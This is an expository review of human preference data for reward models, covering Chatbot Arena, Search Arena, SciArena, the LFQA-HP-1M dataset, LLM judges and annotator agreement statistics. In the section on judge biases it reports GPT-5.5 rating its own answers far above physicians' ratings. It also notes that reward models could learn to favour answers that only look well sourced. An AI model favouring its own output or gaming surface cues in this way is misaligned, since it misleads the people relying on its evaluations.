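*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site of the same name, now called Arena, where visitors vote on answers written by language models. A visitor types any question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. The researchers set no rubric because they thought it would be hard to hold so many people to one standard.

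Showing voters two answers side by side, with no running score, removes two weaknesses of forum votes. Neither answer gets more exposure, and voters can't follow earlier votes. The voter also wrote the question and knows what they wanted from it. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a mistake that is stated confidently.

Anyone can vote, so Chiang and colleagues compare each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same two models. Suppose 9 of the previous 99 voters preferred the second model. A new vote for that model gets a value of (9 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.10, meaning that about one voter in ten would do the same. One such vote is normal, but a long run of them suggests that the visitor is voting at random or trying to promote a model. Sincere people with unusual taste can also fail this check, as they can with GopherCite's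 entry test.

By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over 3 million the following year. Only a small part of this is publicly available for training reward models, which need the text of both answers:

- LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) provided 33,000 conversations with votes. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, contrasted this with the preference data for Meta's Llama 2, which cost an estimated $8 million and was not public.
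- A log from August 2024 lists 1.8 million votes but contains no questions or answers.
- LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year.

Arena has since published the full history of its leaderboards, but these give the models' rankings, not individual votes.

Combining votes from different years creates another difficulty, because voters' standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. Across fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Measurable changes in the questions, such as language and difficulty, didn't explain the increase.

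As far as IP addresses can identify them, individual voters became harsher over time, and people who started voting in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who started in 2023. Chen and colleagues think this happened because people had become used to better AI. But among votes that picked a winner, the share won by the stronger model showed no trend in 2024. Developers can therefore pool votes from different periods more safely when those votes pick a winner than when they rate both answers as bad.

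### How citations affect votes

Search Arena is a section of the same site for models that search the web and cite what they find. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes collected over seven weeks that spring. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and 58% of the questions were in English. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact. Most of the rest needed a longer answer, such as an explanation, an analysis or a recommendation.

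To check that users weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat every disagreement as a user error, since only the user knows what they had in mind when they asked.

To find out what sways voters, the researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)$$

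Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the overall strengths of the two *models*, $z$ is how far answer A exceeds answer B on some feature, in standardized units, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the feature's effect. For the number of citations, $\gamma$ was 0.209, so between two equally strong models, a lead of one standardized unit raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. For length, $\gamma$ was 0.334, so the same lead raises the chance to about 58%.

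More citations are a good reason to prefer an answer if they support its claims. In about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model compare each claim with the web page cited for it. Supporting citations had a $\gamma$ of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an irrelevant citation was associated with almost as large a gain as a supporting one. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so voters didn't seem to punish them.

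These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also be better in ways the researchers didn't measure. But it is hard to explain why the two figures are nearly equal if voters were opening the links. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to favour answers that merely look well sourced. Nakano and colleagues saw a similar risk in WebGPT's labels.

Voters also liked answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disliked those that cited Wikipedia. After looking at some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia pages are often too broad for the question or too out of date for questions about news.

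### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same format to questions about scientific literature. For the initial phase, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. The site is also open to other researchers, and by January 2026 it had 20,832 votes on 47 models. A third of the questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and nearly half asked about the state of the art or open problems in a field.

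For each question, the system retrieves 30 passages from scientific papers and gives them to both models, so differences between the answers come from how the models use the evidence, not how well they search for it. The system also converts both answers to a uniform plain-text style so that headings and bold type can't sway voters.

The researchers' votes were more consistent than Search Arena's. A second expert from a similar field made the same choice 82% of the time, and people who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time. Three of the authors also reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community. They couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject. Of the rest, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

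Citations influenced these voters in a more sensible way.

| Effect on the vote ($\gamma$) | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

Expertise may explain the difference between the two sites, but SciArena's voters also had training, and its answers varied less in style and drew on the same passages. Zhao and colleagues also counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the last row isn't an exact comparison. Still, the results show that voters don't always reward citations indiscriminately.

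Zhao and colleagues also used 2,000 of the votes to test whether language models can pick the answer that the voting researchers preferred. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 2025 models they tried, did so 65.1% of the time.

### Newer arenas and checks on voters

In 2026, arenas began to check whether voters read the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran for four days, online and at a conference on language models, and excluded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. Nearly a quarter of its 1,685 votes failed this or other checks, although many of the voters were presumably AI researchers. In a second arena, about 9% of votes failed.

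*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) limited its dataset of votes on AI-built websites to comparisons in which the user had spent between one and ten minutes trying out the sites. The dataset contains 6,858 comparisons, of which 6,390 are public. A one-minute minimum would be too short for comparing two long written answers.

Other projects have tried to reach different voters. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's arena, which is aimed at the general public in France and had over 250,000 votes by February 2026. The government publishes the data openly after excluding conversations in which it detects personal information. Another dataset, HUMAINE, has 174,000 votes on 33 models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that HUMAINE includes each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation, so researchers can check whether a model's lead holds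 across groups.

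## LFQA-HP-1M: filtering existing datasets into 1.3 million pairs

LFQA-HP-1M is the largest public preference dataset devoted to long-form questions, with 1.3 million pairs on about 300,000 questions, or roughly four pairs per question. Jahan and colleagues presented it in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. They built it by pooling three existing datasets and removing whatever wasn't a long-form question. They collected no new preferences, so the new work was mostly deciding which questions to keep.

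### Agreeing on which questions count

Jahan and colleagues' published definition of a long-form question excludes bundled questions and requests for advice, opinions or recommendations, but their first version didn't. Five students, none of them co-authors, used that version to label 100 questions from Chatbot Arena as long-form or not. Their comments led to the final definition, and a second round applied it to 100 longer questions from SHP-2.

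Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, was 0.65 in the first round and 0.55 in the second. AC1 corrects for chance as kappa does but is more stable when most items fall into one category. About half the questions in each sample were long-form, so these scores mean that two students gave the same answer roughly 82% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. The second round used a more precise definition but also harder questions, so comparing the rounds can't show whether the rewording helped.

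### Filtering with Llama-4

There were about 900,000 prompts, too many to read by hand, so Jahan and colleagues turned the definition into a yes-or-no prompt with worked examples and tested it on three language models. They chose Meta's Llama-4 Scout, which did almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and cost $0.08 per million input tokens instead of $5.

On the second 100 questions, Llama-4 had a precision of 0.92 (the share of accepted questions that were long-form) and a recall of 0.59 (the share of long-form questions it accepted). These figures are consistent with Llama-4 accepting 36 questions, including 33 of 56 that the students had marked as long-form.

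The paper states that the final definition improved every measure, but its own table shows recall falling for all three models. The two sets of figures also aren't comparable, because those for the original definition are consistent with an average over long-form and other questions, while those for the final definition cover only long-form questions. The reported figures imply that Llama-4 accepted 72 questions under the original definition, 48 of them correctly. The final definition therefore cut wrong acceptances from 24 to 3 but raised missed long-form questions from 8 to 23. This trade-off is sensible because far more material was available than the dataset needed.

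But the test had only 36 accepted questions, so the 95% interval for precision runs from about 78% to 97%. If the same range holds for the full dataset, roughly 9,000 to 65,000 of its 300,000 questions don't meet the definition.

To save money, Jahan and colleagues sent Llama-4 ten questions per request. Larger batches saved little more and lowered accuracy. They also considered keeping only decisions the model gave a probability of 100%, which covered 78% of the test sample. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.7174 with this restriction, the same as they report without it. They still found that batches of ten worked best with the restriction. The paper doesn't give separate precision and recall for that combination, so 0.92 and 0.59 are only a guide to the filter that produced the dataset.

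### The check on ELI5

Jahan and colleagues then ran the filter on SHP-2's 24,331 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, treating all of them as long-form. They report 95.89% accuracy, but this counts only the 20,048 questions on which Llama-4 was fully confident, of which it accepted 19,224 and rejected 824. A filter that keeps only confident decisions would also lose the other 4,283 questions. The accepted questions make up 79% of the full 24,331.

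This check can't detect wrong acceptances because it assumes there is nothing to reject, so a filter that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The filter found only 59% in the mixed sample, but this check suggests that it misses fewer typical "why" questions than that result implied.

### Nearly all the labels come from votes

The paper describes LFQA-HP-1M as 1.3 million human preference annotations, but the sizes of its three sources show that few of the annotations can come from someone choosing between two answers.

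| Source | Pairs before filtering | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| SHP-2 | 4.8 million | Reddit and Stack Exchange voters, inferred from scores |
| Chatbot Arena | 33,000, plus 3,300 expert labels | Visitors to the site; experts |
| LFQA-Eval | About 17,000 | Experts and other annotators |

The two smaller sources would supply about 53,000 pairs, or 4% of the total, even if the filter had removed nothing from them. Their real share is probably below 3%, since the students accepted only about half of the Chatbot Arena questions they saw. At least 96% of the labels are therefore inferred from forum scores. The paper obscures this slightly by saying that SHP-2 has 4.8 million responses, whereas *SHP-2* reports 4.8 million preferences.

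LFQA-Eval is the source closest to paid annotation. In *lfqa_eval*, Xu, Song and colleagues combined their own expert judgements with earlier comparisons from *Hurdles to Progress* and WebGPT. WebGPT's public release has more than 19,000 comparisons, including some ties, so it probably accounts for most of the 17,000 pairs.

Most pairs in LFQA-HP-1M come from SHP-2, which contains only human-written answers, so at most about one pair in 25 includes an answer from a language model. Rosset and colleagues found that a reward model trained on upvotes alone ranked machine-written answers worse than chance, and filtering the questions more carefully does not fix this problem.

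### Nine rubrics and their weights

To find out what the labels reward, Jahan and colleagues scored answers on nine rubrics, or separate criteria of quality. They used a sample of 5,074 pairs, with 70% for training and the rest divided equally between development and testing. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the preferred answer from the differences between the two answers' scores:

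$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \text{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})\Bigr)$$

Here $x_{A,k}$ is answer A's score on rubric $k$, and $w_k$ is that rubric's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each answer's overall score replaced by a weighted sum of its nine rubric scores.

| Rubric | How they scored it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Language model, 1 to 5 | 0.591 |
| Completeness | Language model, 1 to 5 | 0.407 |
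| Conciseness | Lexical density, the share of words that carry content | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | Language model, yes or no | 0.121 |
| Fluency | Language model, 1 to 3 | 0.092 |
| Factuality | VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them | 0.052 |
| Specificity | Classifier developed for company earnings calls | 0.042 |
| Grammar | LanguageTool, a grammar checker | −0.038 |
| Relevance | Language model, 1 to 5 | −0.308 |

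If the scores entered the regression on these scales, a one-point advantage in coherence gives an otherwise equal answer a 64% chance of being preferred, while a one-point advantage in relevance gives it only a 42% chance.

People surely don't dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that relevance may differ little between the two answers, or that long, overly detailed answers get high relevance scores but lose the comparison. Neither explanation is fully convincing. If relevance hardly varied between answers, the regression would have little basis for giving it a large weight. The prompt for scoring relevance also mentions penalizing redundancy and excess information, so padding should lower the score.

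A more likely cause is overlap between the rubrics. Similar prompts produced the scores for relevance, coherence and completeness, and an answer that does well on one will usually do well on the others. The regression weight for relevance reflects only what the other two scores don't already explain, so it can easily be negative. An answer one point higher on all three would have a 67% chance of winning. The paper doesn't report the correlations between rubrics or the uncertainty of the weights, which would show whether overlap is the cause.

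The low weight on factuality could mean that voters rarely check claims, or that VeriScore measures accuracy poorly on forum answers. Either way, a model learning to reproduce these labels would get little training signal to favour true answers over false ones.

### How well language models predict the labels

Jahan and colleagues also tested three LLM judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. Each judged every pair three times, and its majority choice counted. GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 69.4% of the time, Llama-4 Scout 68.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.3%. The regression matched Gemini at 68.3%. It shows which criteria led to each prediction, but it isn't a cheap substitute for the judges because language models produce most of the scores it relies on.

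The size of the test set is unclear. Fifteen per cent of 5,074 is 761 pairs, but the paper also gives 1,416, and its error counts for each judge imply about 1,365. The 95% margin of error is 3.3 percentage points with 761 pairs and 2.4 with 1,416, so a lead of about one point is within the margin of error at any of these sizes. When the researchers reran the test with more randomness and a single attempt per pair, Gemini came first with 69.3%, and GPT-4o fell just below the regression.

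The sample isn't typical of the dataset either. Chatbot Arena and LFQA-Eval supply 30% of it, against at most 4% of the whole.

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes must be errors in the labels. Suppose one label in five were wrong at random. A perfect judge would then match only 80% of the labels, and a judge that matched 69% would be right about 82% of the time. Jahan and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same pairs, so there is no human score to compare with 69%.

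### Cycles, order, length and spelling

The paper's other tests check the judges for inconsistency. GPT-4o produced preference cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) in 4.7% of the cases tested, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of all sets of three answers, or in 50% if the test leaves out sets where the first two choices already rule out a cycle, as the paper seems to do. All three judges did much better than chance, but 15.3% is still high for a judge that is supposed to rank answers. We can't tell from the forum labels whether people are more consistent, because those labels come from comparing numerical scores, which can never produce a cycle.

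Swapping the order of the answers changed accuracy by +0.5 points for GPT-4o, −1.7 for Llama-4 and −2.0 for Gemini. These changes are small, but accuracy is a poor test of position bias. A judge that reversed its choice on 200 pairs would have the same accuracy if 100 choices became right and 100 became wrong. Counting the reversed choices would be more informative.

To test for length bias, the researchers examined pairs on which the judge and the label disagreed. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of its 419 disagreements (59%), Gemini in 248 of 432 (57%) and Llama-4 in 232 of 431 (54%). The first two shares differ from an even split by more than chance would explain. But an even split is the right baseline only if the labels favour longer and shorter answers equally often, and the paper doesn't report how often they favour each. If most labels favoured the shorter answer, even a judge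 that ignored length would choose the longer one in most disagreements.

Finally, they used software to alter the answers in ways that had fooled a smaller model. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6% of its original value, and misspelling important words lowered it by 10.7%, from about 69% to 62%. Jahan and colleagues consider this a weakness, arguing that such changes shouldn't affect human preference. That seems right for synonyms, but a careful reader might well prefer an answer without misspellings.

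### Judges released since then

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two judges from 2025. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges, including models released up to March 2026. On MT-Bench, which has expert labels for 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o matched 83.2% of the labels, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched 84.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%. On JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%. Newer models were much better at recognizing a correct answer but barely better at predicting which answer people preferred. Norman and colleagues switched off the newer models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so results might differ in normal use.

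The MT-Bench percentages are far higher than the 69% on LFQA-HP-1M, but they leave out pairs that the experts called a tie. Kappa, which includes those pairs, was only 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the percentages and kappa to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. At that rate, however, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, while a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the ties.

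Two other studies tested judges on longer material. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 comparisons of answers to exam and ELI5 questions, choosing answers of similar quality to make the task hard. Annotators with relevant training compared each answer with a checked reference answer and could declare a tie. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people submit their own data and vote on two complete analyses by AI agents, with reports averaging 13 pages. The table also includes o3's result on the votes that Zhao and colleagues collected from researchers.

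| Judge | Comparisons | Agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert labels from Xu and colleagues | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | Expert labels from Xu and colleagues | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o | LFQA-E | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | LFQA-E | 62.5% |
| o3 | SciArena | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | DSArena | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DSArena | 67.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | DSArena | 66.6% |

Scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable. The expert set also has only about 260 pairs, so its margin of error is nearly six points. LFQA-E scores are lower partly because the judges rarely declared a tie. When the annotators called a pair of English answers equal, GPT-4o agreed only 9% of the time. Still, judges from late 2026 match people's choices on long reports about as often as GPT-4o matched the labels in LFQA-HP-1M.

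How much model judges can still improve depends on how often people agree with one another. On LFQA-E, three annotators with doctorates matched the labels 79.9% of the time, 17 points above GPT-5. In SciArena, two experts agreed 82% of the time, as expected if each independently picked the better answer 90% of the time. In that case, a perfect judge would match a single expert 90% of the time, well above o3's rate.

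On some tasks the ceiling is much lower. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed only 58% of the time, while the LLM judge matched an individual expert 68% of the time. By the same reasoning, a perfect judge would have reached 70%. With only ten pairs, however, the 95% interval for the LLM judge runs from 54% to 80%.

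*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found, on descriptions of computer code, that the comparison is less fair when researchers combine several people's labels into one. A combined label is steadier than any one person's choice, so it is easier to match. A judge can then appear to equal or surpass people simply because its test is easier, especially where raters disagree.

### Biases in newer judges

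Preferring longer answers is a fault only if the extra length adds nothing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges favour length itself or the content it adds by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured the padded versions, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the concise ones. All five judges usually chose the complete answer over the shortened one, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. Some of GPT-4o's choices of longer answers in LFQA-HP-1M may therefore have been reasonable.

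*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that the small model GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, while Claude Opus 4.8 was almost neutral. On ordinary MT-Bench answers, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and choice for any of their 21 judges, so tests that use deliberately padded answers may exaggerate how much length matters in practice.

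The order of the answers still affects some judges. Norman and colleagues measured how often judges changed their choice when the answers were swapped, and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Repeating the same question doesn't reveal this effect. Qwen 3 8B's judgments were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

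A judge model may also favour its own writing. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had asked in practice. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. The judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system, a specialized medical tool, but ordered the others differently. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians did, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with theirs (−0.20). The correlation was still negative (−0.07) when the three judges were combined.

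In DSArena, users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for the three judges. In the 37 comparisons where the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct, they chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while users chose it 41% of the time. Correctness here is the judges' own assessment, which could be wrong. But if they were mostly right, a reward model trained to match users more closely would learn to score reports with better figures above more correct ones.

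## How often annotators agree, and why they differ

If two careful people often choose different answers from the same pair, a reward model can't match both. WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. What this rate implies about label quality depends on why they disagreed the other 27% of the time.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. Suppose Ann and Ben judge the same 100 pairs:

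| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Ann chooses B | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

They make the same choice on 40 + 33 = 73 pairs, so their agreement rate is 73%. But two people who tossed coins would agree on about 50 pairs. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Ann chooses A 55% of the time and Ben 52%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A on 28.6% of pairs (0.55 × 0.52) and both would choose B on 21.6%, so $p_e$ is 0.502. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.46, which means their agreement rate is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

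Kappa can be low even when the agreement rate is high, if one label is much more common than the others. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged how well legal documents supported each answer. Any two models agreed 84.3% of the time on average. But 86% of the labels were "fully supported", so judges choosing at random in the same proportions would agree about 75% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.38. Preference pairs rarely have this problem, because developers can randomize which answer appears as A.

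Researchers use Cohen's kappa for two annotators and Fleiss' kappa for more. For scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better", they often use a weighted version:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of pairs that one annotator placed at step $i$ and the other at step $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The two ends of a five-step scale are four steps apart, so a disagreement between them counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step.

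### The measurements side by side

MultiPref is useful for studying agreement because four people labelled every pair of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts. Two of the four labels come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. About 26% of the labels are ties.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computed kappa for MultiPref and for HelpSteer2, the NVIDIA dataset that preceded HelpSteer2-Preference. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between two answers' scores as the preference. For *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students compared pairs of AI answers in Chinese.

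| Labels | Who judged what | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | Trained contractors; about 100 shared pairs | A tie and a choice count as half an agreement | 73%; 74% with the researchers |
| Rosset and colleagues | At least three annotators per pair; 500 hard research questions | Not allowed | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three doctoral students; 300 pairs | Allowed | 77% to 80% |
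| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | Four annotators per pair; chatbot prompts | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Three to five annotators per pair; chatbot prompts | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.39 |

These figures are on different scales. Rosset and colleagues used six steps, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". If they computed kappa on which answer won, 0.42 corresponds to about 71% agreement, close to WebGPT's figure. If they computed it on all six steps, and annotators used the steps about equally often, two people chose the same step about 52% of the time. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, so if preferences followed a bell curve, 0.27 and 0.39 would mean that two annotators leaned towards the same answer about 59% and 63% of the time.

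The treatment of ties can matter even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from different AI systems. Two people gave the same label 44% of the time and made opposite choices 10% of the time, because most disagreements were between a tie and a choice. If both figures cover the same judgements, counting a tie against a choice as half an agreement, as Nakano and colleagues did, would raise agreement from 44% to 67%.

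Filtering also changes the agreement figures. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for the initial helpfulness scores and 0.706 after the team kept only the three most similar sets of ratings for each sample and removed annotators it considered unreliable. The 0.389 in the table is lower partly because Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded labels to study the disagreements.

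WebGPT and MultiPref also differ in their questions and annotators. WebGPT's contractors had detailed criteria and mostly judged explanations, while MultiPref's prompts include creative writing and potentially harmful requests. So MultiPref's lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean that its annotators were less careful.

### Asking the same person again

Two annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because they have lasting differences in taste or knowledge. Asking the same annotator again a few days later helps separate these cases, since taste and knowledge should change little in that time.

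For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The team considered the weaker preferences too inconsistent and used only the strong ones to train and test its reward model.

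People in this study agreed with themselves less often than WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another, but the tasks were very different. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Their feelings about a chatbot mentioning their private life may vary more from day to day than their view of an explanation of inflation would. A change from a preference to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, whereas WebGPT's team would have counted it as half an agreement. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the self-agreement rate runs from about 57% to 79%.

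The researchers who voted in SciArena were much more consistent. They made the same choice 94% of the time when they voted again, but a second expert agreed with them only 82% of the time. If random mistakes were the only cause of disagreement, two experts would also have agreed about 94% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences between the experts, unless memory of their earlier votes made the researchers more consistent.

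### What 73% agreement implies

A simple model turns an agreement rate into an error rate. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently picks the worse one with probability $e$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

For 73% agreement, $e$ is about 0.16. A perfect reward model, which always prefers the better answer, would match a single label only 84% of the time. The majority of three labels would be right with probability $(1-e)^3 + 3e(1-e)^2$, or about 93%.

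| Agreement rate | Each annotator's error rate | Perfect model's match with one label | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| 73% | 16% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

By this reasoning, tripling the labelling work on WebGPT's comparisons would cut the share of wrong labels from 16% to 7%. Adding two more labels per pair after that would only cut it from 7% to 3%.

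Under the same model, the researchers' own choices may not be a reliable standard. If WebGPT's contractors erred 16% of the time and the researchers never did, the two groups would have agreed on 84% of pairs. They agreed on 74%, which implies that the researchers, who wrote the instructions, erred about 15% of the time, almost as often as the contractors.

### Shared errors and toss-ups

Annotators' errors are sometimes correlated. Suppose some pairs contain a confident false claim, and 80% of annotators miss it and choose the worse answer. Two annotators would still agree on 68% of these pairs, because most people make the same mistake. That is close to 73%, so the agreement rate would not reveal the problem. Collecting more labels would make the result worse. A single label would be right 20% of the time, the majority of three about 10% and the majority of five about 6%.

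WebGPT's contractors judged support rather than truth, so everyone who trusted the same mistaken source would make the same mistake.

High agreement between language models has the same weakness. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, six models agreed with one another 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for the students. The models may have made fewer mistakes, but they may also have shared biases.

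The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. If annotators instead all agreed on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the other 54%, the agreement rate would still be 73% (46% plus half of 54%). But random choices can't be predicted, so the best possible reward model would match only 73% of single labels, not 84%. Collecting more labels for the random pairs wouldn't help, because neither answer is better. For any mixture of easy and hard pairs with 73% agreement, the limit lies between 73% and 84%.

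Three labels per pair aren't enough to tell whether a dataset has independent 16% errors or a mixture of easy pairs and toss-ups, because all three annotators agree on 59.5% of pairs in both cases. Distinguishing them takes at least four labels per pair, and with four the difference is still small. All four annotators would agree on 50% of pairs with independent errors and 53% with the mixture.

### Diverging Preferences

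Zhang and colleagues read the pairs of answers to try to find out why annotators disagree. MultiPref's creators and NVIDIA, which made HelpSteer2, had published only combined labels, so the team obtained and released the individual annotators' labels. MultiPref's labels came from 189 people recruited through Prolific, and HelpSteer2's came from about 1,000 recruited through Scale AI.

They called a pair *diverging* if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

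These percentages alone don't show that people had different tastes. If four annotators each erred independently 16% of the time, they would split on half of all pairs even if every pair had a clearly better answer. The argument for genuine disagreement depends on Zhang and colleagues' reading of the pairs. They developed ten categories of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, then three of them independently classified 50 new pairs from each.

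| Cause of the disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the software and the other plays the part | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
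| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
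| Ways of refusing | Two replies that challenge a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A method for finding prime numbers, offered for a different problem | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Disagreements over safety and refusal style are common only in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers. They would matter little for questions like those on ELI5, where length, format, technical level and errors matter more.

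Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, technical level and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator error. The table shows only that reasonable people *could* disagree about most of these pairs, not that the annotators disagreed because of these factors. It has no category for carelessness, since "errors" means mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts. Almost any two long answers also differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even if an annotator clicked the wrong button.

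The three readers also had trouble agreeing. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. The shares are also rough because they come from samples of 50. The 95% interval for the share of errors runs from about 7% to 26% in MultiPref and from about 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2.

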